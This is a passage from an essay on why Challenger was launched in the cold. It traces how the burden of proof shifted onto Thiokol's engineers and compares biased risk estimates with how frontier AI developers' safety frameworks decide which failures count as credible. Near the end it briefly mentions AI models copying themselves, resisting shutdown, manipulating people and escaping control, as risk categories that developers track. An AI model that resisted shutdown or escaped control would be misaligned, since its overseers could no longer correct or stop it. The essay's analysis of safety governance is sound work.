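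Feynman told Lund that Lund was looking for a yes-or-no answer where there was only a probability. Hot gas could reach a ring only through a hole in the putty, so a flight on which no hole formed was little evidence about the seals. Blow-by in warm weather could have another cause, and cold could still make blow-by more likely. The engineers had explained why cold should slow the ring down, and "when you don't have any data, you have to use reason". But even Russell, who had agreed with the 53°F limit, told the Commission that Mulloy's presentation had been very logical.

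Mulloy's argument was flawed because it relied on one good seal, and the engineers were questioning whether that seal would work in the cold. Hardy answered that the secondary ring would be in position if gas got past the primary, but under NASA's Critical Items List, reviewers were not supposed to count on that backup. Mulloy defended the point before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident on 26 February. He said that the joint hardly opened during the first 170 milliseconds, so it still had two working seals then.

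Boisjoly's own chart supported this for ordinary temperatures, but he feared that cold would delay the primary ring beyond those 170 milliseconds. Feynman asked him whether a cold ring that had sat compressed since its leak check, 28 days earlier, might leave a gap from the start. Boisjoly said that was possible.

Most of the other evidence could support either side, depending on who had to prove what.

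| Evidence | If someone must show that the launch is safe | If someone must show that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Blow-by at both 53°F and 75°F | Nobody understands what causes it, so cold may make it worse | Nobody has shown that cold is the cause |
| Two small-scale gas tests at 30°F (−1°C) without blow-by | The gap in the test rig did not open as a real joint does | The ring sealed at 30°F |
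| A ground firing in air at 36°F (2°C) without blow-by | Technicians had filled holes in the putty, and the rings were at about 47°F (8°C) | A full-size motor worked in the cold |
| No joint temperature in the launch rules | Nobody has tested the full joint at 29°F | The launch breaks no rule |

### The half-hour caucus

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line so that Thiokol could talk privately. Mulloy insisted to the Commission that Marshall had not ordered this, and McDonald could not say that it had. Just before the break, McDonald remarked that the secondary ring was in a better position to seal than the primary. He testified that he had meant this only as something to evaluate, and that cold was bad for both rings, but Hardy took the remark as support for launching.

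The caucus lasted about 30 minutes. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah plant, said they would have to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson walked up the table, put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he felt he was not getting through. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

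Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran the space division, agreed to recommend launching. Mason told the Commission that he had polled only the managers because he knew the group would not be unanimous. He believed two of the engineering managers supported the launch, but conceded that nobody had announced a change of mind. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favor of launching. Mason never asked Russell, who had wondered whether he would have the courage to say no if asked.

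The tests behind the claimed safety factor of three against erosion were the only evidence Kilminster could name that had not already come up in the teleconference. The managers accepted that cold might slow the primary ring and cause more erosion, but argued that the safety factor was large enough to allow for this. They also expected the secondary ring to seal if the primary did not.

Boisjoly agreed that a ring that had already sealed had enough margin against erosion by a jet of gas. But he was worried about blow-by, which the 27 tests behind Thiokol's erosion model did not include, so the new argument did not address the engineers' concern.

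At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation, which stated that the temperature data were "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blow-by". Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait. Robert Rummel, a member of the Commission, said that in his experience you didn't fly when there was real doubt about a flight's safety.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster did.

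### A proof that nobody could give

Lund gave the clearest account of the reversal. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim that the motors were ready, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers tried to find a way to prove that the motor would not work, but could not. Lund said he realized only several days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who said that Thiokol had to prove the danger at the meeting "beyond a shadow of a doubt".

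McDonald contrasted this with earlier reviews, in which Marshall had questioned him closely about very minor defects, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing. Thompson had also known Marshall's staff as careful and conservative. The engineers had prepared for a review in which doubt was enough to stop a launch, and he said they would probably have put together more material if they had expected Marshall to reject their recommendation.

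These accounts are not fully independent. The witnesses worked together, had discussed the meeting and were testifying after seven deaths. Kilminster denied feeling that he had to prove the launch unsafe and said NASA had only asked Thiokol to look at the data again. Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to his thinking. But Lund's account did not make him look better, because he had voted for the launch and was admitting that he had failed to notice the reversal.

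Hardy's promise not to overrule the contractor is good evidence on the other side, because it meant that Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first answer. When Rogers put this to Lund, he replied that he hadn't known NASA would accept a refusal, since it had not accepted Thiokol's first one. The formal rule still favored waiting, but Lund, who was responsible for Thiokol's engineering, believed he had to prove that the launch was unsafe. His wish to satisfy an important customer may have contributed to that belief.

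Feynman explained to Boisjoly why no one could have proved before the launch that cold seals would fail. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so the prediction would have been wrong about those five.

Suppose each joint had a one in six chance of failing in the cold, independently of the others. Any particular joint would probably hold, but the chance that all six would hold is (5/6)⁶, or about 33 percent, so the shuttle would be lost two times out of three. Even if each joint had slightly less than a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing the shuttle would be 10 percent. No bench test of a few rings could show that a particular joint would fail when it had a 98 percent chance of holding.

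Feynman then suggested that Boisjoly was really claiming that the probability of failure had risen to an intolerable level, and Boisjoly agreed. The reasons he had given on the teleconference supported that claim, which did not require him to predict that any joint would fail.

The need for proof also affected how Thiokol's managers thought about waiting. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the Commission, asked Mason why they could not have waited a day. Mason said they would not have gained more information. "You would have gained temperature," Kutyna answered. A warmer launch would have been safer even if nobody had learned more about the seals.

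### Numbers from one side only

During the teleconference, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness". When someone again asked for supporting data, he said he had only what was on the charts. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get more measurements of how the rubber sprang back, but broken machines and competing priorities at the plant had delayed the tests. Because the engineers now had to prove their case, the missing measurements weakened their objection rather than the case for launching.

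NASA did not hold its own confidence to the same standard. In its 1985 analysis for the Galileo mission, it had defended engineering judgment as a substitute for calculated probabilities, but on the teleconference Boisjoly's judgment was not enough without data. The managers could not quantify the effect of the cold either, yet they approved the launch. When Sally Ride asked Mason whether Thiokol had tested the timing of the seals at around 30°F, he said it had not, and that nobody had enough information to quantify the effect.

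The same thing happened with the temperature limit. The engineers had to defend 53°F against every warmer flight with blow-by and every colder test without it, while the recommendation to launch contained no minimum temperature. When Arthur Walker of the Commission asked whether 28°F would have made a difference, Mason said Thiokol had considered one specific condition and had not looked for a threshold. Lund admitted that Thiokol would have refused to launch at 9 or 10°F (about −12°C). The managers therefore agreed that the seals would become too cold at some point, but could not say how far above that point the launch temperature was.

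It was reasonable to ask Boisjoly for numbers. A plot of all the flights would have helped him, and a rough estimate from each side would have shown how far apart they were. He might have guessed a one in ten chance of disaster, which would have been no less rigorous than management's one in 100,000. But even that number would not have proved that the launch was unsafe, because it still implied a nine in ten chance of success.

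### Ice on the launch pad

Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter, had a similar experience the next morning. Crews had left water running overnight to keep pipes on the launch pad from freezing, and large amounts of ice had formed on the tower beside the shuttle. Rockwell worried that ice bouncing off the launch platform, or sucked in by the boosters as they ignited, would damage the orbiter's heat-shielding tiles.

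At a 9 a.m. meeting, Robert Glaysher of Rockwell said his company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, had told a NASA official that serious damage was probably unlikely but he could not rule it out. He later told investigators that NASA normally asked Rockwell to prove that a launch was safe, and that this time Rockwell could not.

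The Commission found that NASA had appeared to require Rockwell to prove the launch unsafe. It described the teleconference differently, finding that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Rockwell's case, which concerned ice, matters because the hazard, the contractor and the NASA officials were all different from those in the teleconference. Arnold Aldrich ran the 9 a.m. meeting on the ice and knew nothing of Thiokol's objections, so Mulloy's and Hardy's forceful manner cannot explain what happened there.

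Rockwell's case is less clear-cut than Thiokol's, though. Engineers at Kennedy and Houston had calculated that falling ice would not reach the orbiter, and those at Kennedy found that this held even if the wind rose from 10 to 15 knots. NASA had therefore done some of the work of showing that the launch was safe. Rockwell never said "no-go", and the Commission, like Aldrich, found it hard to read Rockwell's statement as a recommendation against launching. Rockwell first said that it could not give 100 percent assurance, which would be true of any launch, so NASA also needed to know how much less than 100 percent the company meant.

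## Whether pressure worked through exaggeration, lost warnings or sincere belief

Management's estimate that one flight in 100,000 would end in the loss of a shuttle fitted NASA's plans far better than the engineers' estimate of one in 100. In 1985 NASA expected to fly 24 missions a year by 1990. At one in 100, it would lose one of its four shuttles about every four years, and would have a 30 percent chance of flying at that rate for five years without a loss. At one in 100,000, it would lose a shuttle about every 4,000 years.

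Managers therefore had a motive to prefer the low figure, but that does not show how they came to use it. Feynman suggested that NASA may have wanted to convince the government of its perfection to keep funds coming, or that managers may have sincerely believed the figure, which to him showed an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. But sincere belief and poor communication can occur separately. Warnings may never have reached the managers, or managers may have heard them and still thought the risk was tiny.

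### A schedule beyond NASA's means

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical. Both promises depended on flying often, since more flights meant a lower cost per flight. On 4 July 1982, as the last test flight ended, President Reagan made the shuttle the main launcher for military and civilian government missions. The Commission later concluded that this reliance on one vehicle had created "a relentless pressure" to fly more, and NASA reprinted that conclusion in its *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

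The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident compared the planned flights with what NASA's staff and equipment could support. A National Academies assessment estimated how many flights the three remaining orbiters could sustain.

| Flights a year | What the number describes |
|---|---|
| About 52 | An early plan for one mission a week |
| 24 | NASA's 1985 projection for 1990 |
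| 15 | The schedule for 1986 |
| 12 to 15 | The most for which two simulators could train crews |
| 9 | Flights in 1985 |
| 8 to 10 | What three orbiters could sustain, after a two-year build-up |

The nine flights of 1985 had already strained the program. NASA had cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million needed for the orbiters' spare parts and logistics, and suppliers had delivered only 32,000 of 50,000 planned items. Before Challenger's last flight, technicians took 45 of the about 300 parts it needed from other orbiters. Some contract employees at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. Fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from the shuttle Columbia on 6 January 1986, less than five minutes before a planned launch. Astronaut Henry Hartsfield said crews would soon have been "up against a wall" for training time. The Los Angeles Times' *Poor Management for Shuttle Charged*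 (1986) reports that a member of the Commission said the program would have come to a halt by June even without the accident.

Paying customers and politicians made the schedule harder to keep. NASA usually agreed when a customer asked to move a satellite to another flight, and never charged the penalties its agreements allowed. One such request changed the cargo of four flights, including Challenger's last. NASA also added Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson to crews at short notice. To make room for Nelson, it moved a Hughes company payload specialist to Challenger's last flight. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson Space Center, said that his staff had complained about late changes but that the political advantages had outweighed their objections.

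The pace of flights also affected what reviewers knew about the seals. NASA held the headquarters review for Challenger on 15 January, while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Inspectors found erosion in one of that mission's field joints and damage in both nozzle joints, but they finished on 19 January, too late for the formal review. On a slower schedule, headquarters would have known about this damage at the review, although similar damage had not stopped earlier flights.

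None of this means that someone ordered the launch. After the accident, rumors spread that officials had wanted Challenger in orbit for Reagan's State of the Union address. Everyone with a key role in the decision denied under oath that there had been outside pressure. The people who would have arranged a broadcast with the crew said no one had planned one, and NASA did not schedule them during the first 48 hours of a flight.

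The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) described outside pressure that built more slowly. Congress and the White House had wanted the shuttle to carry most of the non-communist world's payloads reliably and at competitive prices. The committee, which authorized NASA's funds, admitted that it had helped create the pressure to fly. Nelson, who had flown on 61-C, was in the group that steered its inquiry.

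### Fees for low costs

Thiokol's contract gave it little financial reason to spend more on the joint. From 1980 to 1983, NASA paid the company's costs plus a fee that depended on its performance, and consistently rated that performance "Excellent-Plus" or "Superior". From July 1983, the fee depended on keeping costs down, although NASA could impose penalties for late deliveries or an accident that the boosters caused. At the time of the Challenger accident, Thiokol was eligible for a fee that was probably about $75 million.

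A separate contract covered preparing shuttles at Kennedy. The contractor could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for low costs and successful flights. NASA could reward the contractor's safety record through a different fee, worth at most 1 percent.

The $75 million fee is weaker evidence about the night before the launch than it may appear. Thiokol had already delivered Challenger's motors, so waiting for warmer weather would not obviously have reduced its fee, whereas an accident could lead to a penalty. The Commission's view that Thiokol wanted to accommodate a major customer does not depend on the fee, because a company can fear annoying a customer it relies on for future work even if the current contract includes no penalty for doing so.

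### A safety staff that nobody mentioned

After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. No one had thought to invite a safety or quality representative to the teleconference with Thiokol, and the team that managed the countdown did not include one.

NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality. Of his staff of 20, two worked on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

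The centers had more people but less independence. Marshall's quality office reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware the office was supposed to check. Most of Kennedy's safety and quality offices reported to managers responsible for getting shuttles ready. A panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA let it lapse around 1981, after the development phase.

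Marshall's quality office also lost staff as the number of flights rose. The Commission thought NASA had cut safety work because it expected routine operations to need less of it. The cuts made the belief in a safe shuttle harder to correct, since they reduced the staff who could have shown that flights were not yet routine. Wiley Bunn, who ran the quality office, said his staff had the data on damaged seals but had never assembled them. He said the trend "just jumps off the page at you" once the data are put together.

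### The case that managers knew

The harshest explanation is that managers knew how dangerous the shuttle was and concealed it. Vaughan called one form of this explanation the "amoral calculator" view, in which officials weigh the benefits of breaking rules against the drawbacks and knowingly sacrifice safety to keep to the schedule.

There is some evidence of such trades. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that engineers at NASA and Thiokol had recognized the seal problem early enough to redesign the joint before the accident, and that schedule and cost had taken priority over safety. The Commission described a similar choice over Centaur, a rocket stage that was to send two spacecraft toward Jupiter on two shuttle flights in May 1986. Missing the launch period meant waiting a year. NASA had planned safety improvements for a military version of Centaur but did not approve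 them for these flights. After Challenger, it allotted more than $75 million to improve the two stages.

The Centaur decision shows that NASA knowingly accepted less protection in order to launch on time, but not that anyone thought the remaining risk was unacceptable. Any vehicle could be made safer with more time or money, so trading safety for schedule is damning only when the person doing it knows how much danger remains.

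The decision to launch Challenger in the cold fits the calculator view badly. Soon after the accident, NASA expected it to stop shuttle flights for 24 months, or about 730 days. Suppose a manager cared only about the schedule and had been told that the weather would be warm enough in two days. Launching in the cold would be worthwhile only if the chance of a loss was below 2 in 730, or 1 in 365. Such a manager should therefore have waited, even if he accepted the engineers' ordinary estimate of one in 100. NASA's managers could have foreseen a long stop, because the Apollo fire had halted crewed flights for about 20 months.

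The same arithmetic gives a different result for the decision to keep flying in 1985. According to the House committee, NASA was following a 27-month program to correct the joint. Grounding the shuttle for that long would certainly have lost 27 months of flights, more than the 24 months NASA expected to lose after an accident. Someone who counted only flights would therefore have kept launching even if an accident was inevitable. Such a calculation can explain why nobody proposed grounding the fleet, but so can a sincere belief that the joint was safe.

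Feynman's suggestion that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funds has other difficulties. NASA officials also gave the low figure to Ullian, the range safety officer, who did not control their budget. And they flew politicians, including Garn, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled NASA's money. It would have been strange for a manager who privately put the risk at one in 100 to endanger such an important supporter. The offer of seats to politicians is easier to explain if managers thought the shuttle was nearly as safe as an airliner, though a manager who thought it riskier might still have reasoned that Garn would probably return safely and be grateful.

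Feynman's account of the seals also points away from deliberate exaggeration. He wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood erosion. He thought that when engineering work could not keep up with a launch schedule, people subtly changed the criteria, often with seemingly logical arguments, so they could still certify flights in time. Such people respond to schedule pressure without knowingly lying about the result.

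### Where the warnings stopped

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put more weight on lost warnings. It wrote that if the people who decided on the launch had known all the facts, they would very probably have waited. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known that was the engineers' limit. But he testified after seven people had died, when few officials would have said anything else.

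Some warnings were lost through a routine change in reporting rules. Until 1983, Marshall had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the shuttle program office in Houston. A directive of 7 March 1983 limited this to problems with parts that several projects shared or with the connections between them. Martin Raines, the head of safety at Johnson, had submitted the change and later said the old rule was not productive for an operational shuttle. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent its monthly list of open problems to many people, but to only one at Johnson, an engineer in flight control.

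Arnold Aldrich, who ran the program office, searched its records after the accident. Marshall's presentation for flight 41-C in 1984 had included figures for the erosion. A presentation early in 1985 referred back to those figures, and later ones mentioned only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. Marshall and headquarters discussed the seals in the summer of 1985 without involving Aldrich's office. The money for new test casings also went directly between them, so Aldrich did not see the spending that would have alerted him to a problem.

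On the morning of the launch, the team inspecting ice on the launch pad also measured temperatures on the boosters but did not report them. The left booster appeared to be at about 25°F (−4°C), and the right one at about 8°F (−13°C) near its lower end, where the joint failed. The team did not report the readings because the launch rules set no limit for surface temperatures, not because anyone tried to hide them.

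Mulloy rejected the idea that headquarters had not known about the seals. When Rogers asked whom he had told of the concern, he answered, "Everyone, sir." He said the readiness reviews would confirm it. The Commission found this disturbing, because the reviews had not conveyed how serious the concern was and the Challenger review did not mention it.

The Commission wrote that Jesse Moore, the official at the top of the review chain, did not know about the launch constraint or the reason for it. But in an interview that the Commission quoted in another chapter, Moore recalled hearing at a July 1985 review that hot gas had burned both the primary and secondary rings on the April flight, which was the reason for the constraint. Moore therefore knew about the damage but not that it had led to a constraint. He also believed that a leak check at higher pressure would reduce or eliminate the erosion.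 Nobody told him that technicians had already used that pressure on four nozzle joints, and that all four had eroded.

We know who did not pass the warning up before the launch. The night before, Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, suggested alerting Aldrich to a possible delay. Stanley Reinartz, who headed the office, confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter higher. Around midnight, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ice and the booster recovery ships, but apparently not the O-rings. Marshall's director, William Lucas, learned on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching. He did not tell Moore or Aldrich, because he had seen the company's signed recommendation to fly.

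The Commission thought Marshall's management tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. This is a more serious charge than poor communication, because it would mean that managers chose what to pass on. Lucas and Reinartz could still have thought that Thiokol's final answer had settled the matter.

### The House committee's different emphasis

The House committee investigated after the Commission had reported. It held ten hearings with 60 witnesses and could search the Commission's database. It agreed with the Commission that the joint had failed and that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns about temperature. But it thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, rather than poor communication. It said these people had information about the flawed joint and did not act decisively.

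The committee's best evidence was the briefing that NASA headquarters received on 19 August 1985. The committee thought the briefing contained enough information to require immediate and concentrated work on the joint. Because the agency did not take stronger action, the committee concluded that NASA's top technical staff had not understood or fully accepted how serious the problem was. It also found no evidence that telling Moore and Aldrich about the teleconference would have changed the outcome.

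That briefing is a useful test of the lost-warnings explanation. If missing information had been the whole problem, officials should have acted once they had it, but headquarters heard about the damage in detail and kept flying. The test is imperfect because the briefing ended with the advice that it was safe to continue, which gave headquarters a reason to discount the warning. Engineers' fears about cold seals on launch morning were also newer and more urgent than the material in the briefing. The committee's argument is therefore stronger for the previous summer than for the final night.

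The committee also found that NASA distributed large amounts of information with little indication of what mattered. Top managers relied on specialists to interpret it. But the committee saw no evidence that middle managers had suppressed anything they considered significant. This does not explain why they did not consider burned seals significant.

### Structural secrecy and sincere belief

Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she first planned only a conference paper on Challenger, about how an organization's structure keeps people from knowing and understanding things. She later called this structural secrecy. Specialists divide up the work, each level summarizes it for the next, and managers end up not knowing what others in the organization know, although no one has hidden it. The 1983 directive and the temperature readings on launch morning are examples.

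Structural secrecy can also make a mistaken belief look well supported. When Marshall reported that erosion was "not a concern", Aldrich saw the conclusion without the disputed measurements. Any further assurance he asked for would have come from the same office. In Vaughan's account, engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the joint was an acceptable risk.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, NASA's published history of the Marshall center, supports this account. It argues that the Commission oversimplified events by dismissing statements from Marshall's people that they had studied the joint, concluded that it was not hazardous, worked to improve it and told their superiors. Documents from before the accident support some of this. For instance, after a test firing in 1978, Robert Lindstrom, then manager of the shuttle projects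 at Marshall, reported that NASA had no problems requiring immediate attention.

Marshall's former managers later explained that they had given successful firings of whole motors far more weight than the bad results from pressure tests. Alex McCool, who had directed Marshall's structures and propulsion laboratory, admitted that none of them had taken the problem as seriously as they should have. Even Leon Ray, who had criticized the joint since 1977, told investigators that communication at Marshall was very good and that he felt free to call anyone. His account makes it hard to claim that Marshall silenced its critics. Managers knew about Ray's objections and thought the tests had resolved them.

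George Hardy, the former booster manager, gave a reason to distrust those tests. Marshall had tested many parts of the Saturn moon rockets separately before settling on a final design. It ran fewer and milder tests for the shuttle's boosters, mostly on complete motors, to save money in the short term. Before some firings, workers crawled inside the motor and packed extra putty into gaps, which they could not do on a shuttle ready for launch. A manager could honestly conclude from a series of successful firings that the joint worked, even though a tight budget had limited the chance of seeing it fail.

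Pressure probably affected NASA's judgment most through the cuts made years earlier, which affected what evidence existed. No manager had to ignore evidence or skew an estimate for this to happen. Sincerity is therefore a weak defense, because people can honestly believe something and still be responsible for not having tested it.

### Power and responsibility

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related objection to Vaughan in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, arguing that she attributed the launch decision to culture when she should have attributed it to power. If everyone shared a mistaken belief, nobody in particular seems responsible for the launch, although some people on the teleconference had the authority to decide and others could only object. Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineers who had objected to the launch, also held the managers responsible.

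Events at Kennedy after the teleconference support them. McDonald kept arguing for a delay. He said the motor was not qualified for such cold, and that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry if something went wrong. He also cited the ice on the pad and the rough seas that were driving the recovery ships toward shore. The Marshall managers told him that these matters were not his concern and that they would pass them on as advice. McDonald did not believe the launch was safe, but he lacked the authority to stop it.

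Power still matters in Vaughan's account. She told Davies that outside circumstances "trickle down" through an organization in subtle ways, and that she wanted to trace how they affected decisions. On this view, Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders exercised power earlier, when they set budgets and flight rates. By 1986 an engineer at Marshall could take those limits for granted without anyone giving an order. This account places more responsibility on senior officials than the Commission's, which focused on Marshall.

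Shared belief explains the years before the launch well, but it cannot explain the decision on the final night, when managers and engineers openly disagreed. Managers had not needed to overrule Thiokol's engineers on earlier flights, but they did in the caucus that night. The managers may have sincerely believed that the launch was safe, but their view prevailed because they outranked the engineers.

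### What evidence would separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about what managers believed and how they acted when they learned more. If NASA exaggerated, managers should have given higher failure estimates in private than in public. If warnings were lost, managers who received them should have acted differently from those who did not. If managers sincerely believed the joint was safe, they should have found the same arguments reassuring in private, and warnings should have changed their behavior less.

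The available evidence favors sincere belief over exaggeration. Several officials who dealt with the 1983 waiver were privately more confident than their paperwork suggested, because they still counted on the backup ring that NASA had officially stopped relying on. Silveira defended the failure estimate of one in 100,000 even after Challenger, when doing so could only embarrass him. Neither example rules out exaggeration by others at NASA, and interviews after the accident are poor evidence of what people believed before it.

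The evidence on the second point is mixed. Headquarters did not ground the shuttle after the August briefing, and Reinartz and Lucas did not stop the launch after hearing of Thiokol's objection. But no one gave Moore or Aldrich the engineers' case against launching, so we can't know what they would have done.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Tight budgets could limit the tests, the results of the remaining tests could persuade Marshall's engineers that the risk was low, and short summaries could then persuade headquarters. NASA's public promises could also persuade its own staff, since an official who repeatedly tells Congress that the shuttle is safe may come to believe it. The explanations conflict only when we apply them to one person at one time, because someone cannot sincerely believe that the risk is one in 100,000 and also knowingly exaggerate the shuttle's safety by giving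 that figure. But NASA had thousands of employees, and one explanation need not cover all of them.

### The lowest of four honest estimates

An organization can arrive at a biased estimate even if everyone in it is honest and nobody withholds information. Suppose the true probability of loss is 1 in 100, and four reviewers estimate it independently, each as likely to guess too high as too low. Their errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

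The organization now adopts the lowest of the four estimates, perhaps because it allows the launch to go ahead. Each reviewer has about a 16 percent chance of guessing more than ten times too low, so the chance that none of the four does is 0.84⁴, or about 50 percent. The adopted estimate is therefore below 1 in 1,000 about half the time. On a logarithmic scale, it is on average almost exactly ten times too low. The organization avoids underestimating the risk only if all four reviewers guess too high, which happens one time in 16.

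This bias comes from choosing the smallest of the four estimates, since the reviewers' errors would largely cancel out if the organization took the middle of the four instead. People can make that choice without comparing the numbers side by side. They may ask for another analysis whenever a result threatens the schedule and stop when one does not, or they may give the next assignment to whoever was most reassuring last time.

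Selection of this kind could explain only part of the gap at NASA. Management's figure was 1,000 times lower than the engineers'. With errors of this size, an organization would need to choose the lowest of several hundred independent estimates to be that far off on average, though it would need fewer if the errors were larger. The four estimates that Feynman collected for the main engines had a standard deviation of about 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the lowest, management's, was nearly 50 times below their geometric mean. But the four sources were not independent, and NASA did not obtain its figure by choosing among them.

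An auditor who checked only the adopted estimate would find nothing wrong, because the reviewer who produced it had worked honestly. To detect the bias, the auditor would also need to see the three estimates the organization did not use.

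## How commercial incentives could decide which AI failures count as credible

An organization that keeps the lowest of several honest estimates ends up with a biased one, and it has the most reason to do this when the low estimate saves money. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often make judgments that could be biased in this way. Before they release a model, they decide which severe failures are credible, meaning likely enough to guard against. A failure that a developer does not consider credible gets few tests or safeguards and does not delay the release.

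The argument that commercial incentives could distort these decisions has four premises:

1. Developers judge for themselves which severe failures are credible.
2. Little accident data exists to show that a judgment was wrong.
3. Calling a failure credible costs the developer time and money.
4. When the evidence allows several answers, judgment tends to drift toward the cheapest one.

Commercial incentives could decide which AI failures count as credible without anyone lying. But this argument is about a tendency, so even if it is sound, it would not show that a particular developer has misjudged a particular risk.

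### What developers decide for themselves

Developers publish their judgments in safety frameworks, which are rules on the severe risks they test for and on what they do when a model becomes dangerously capable. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Five of them listed these risks:

| Developer | Severe risks in its framework, December 2025 |
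|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
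| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

Anthropic has since replaced the version in this table. All five companies covered weapons and cyberattacks, but only Google DeepMind listed manipulation, and Meta listed neither automated AI research nor loss of control. The companies build similar models by similar methods, so differences between the models probably explain little of this variation. Some of it only reflects how each company arranges its list. For example, OpenAI has no separate category for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, but it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with strong cyber abilities.

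OpenAI sets out in detail how it chooses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk most closely if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
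- Net new: nobody could do this harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can stop it from following.

Each criterion is a sensible way to set priorities, but a risk that fails any one of them is left off the list. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent likely to recognize each criterion when a risk meets it, and their mistakes are independent. A risk that meets all five then has only a 59 percent chance of making the list.

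The requirement that a risk be measurable matters most here, because a failure that nobody can yet test for stays off the main list, however likely it is. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown in a lower class, the "research categories", because it thought the threat models were not mature enough. On the night before Challenger's launch, missing measurements similarly weakened the engineers' objection instead of the case for flying. But OpenAI does more about unmeasured risks than Marshall did, because it promises to develop tests for its research categories and to move a risk up when it meets the criteria.

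OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much difference the choice of criteria can make. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. A critical LessWrong post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but argued that OpenAI should still track it, at least as a research category.

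OpenAI's reasons are coherent and don't show a commercial motive. But the company does assess harmful manipulation, along with loss of control, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI therefore lists more risks for the same models in that framework than in the one it designed for its own decisions.

### From a threat scenario to a signature

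After choosing a risk, the developer has to say what a dangerous model would be able to do, test for it, and decide what the results mean. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, which have nothing to do with NASA's criticality categories. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Judgment enters at every stage:

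| Decision | OpenAI's rule | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| How to define the threat | In biology, High means "meaningful" help that lets a novice create a known threat | How much help is meaningful |
| Which releases to test | Any release with a plausible chance of reaching a level that earlier safeguards do not cover | Whether the chance is plausible |
| Whether the model has reached a level | Automated tests with preset scores, plus "holistic judgment" of all the evidence | How far to trust each test |
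| Whether the safeguards are enough | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Whether to release | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides | Whether to accept the remaining risk |

Some of these rules favor caution. OpenAI tries to test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can order deeper studies by outside experts. If it ordered them mainly when a result threatened a release, the final estimates would drift downward even if every study was honest. OpenAI also plans periodic studies to check its automated tests, and these would reduce the bias if they were done regardless of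 the test results.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without its participation. A board committee can review those decisions and the full board can reverse them, but ordinarily the person who accepts the remaining risk is also responsible for the company's revenue. Similarly, the NASA official who chaired the final readiness review was also in charge of the shuttle program's flights.

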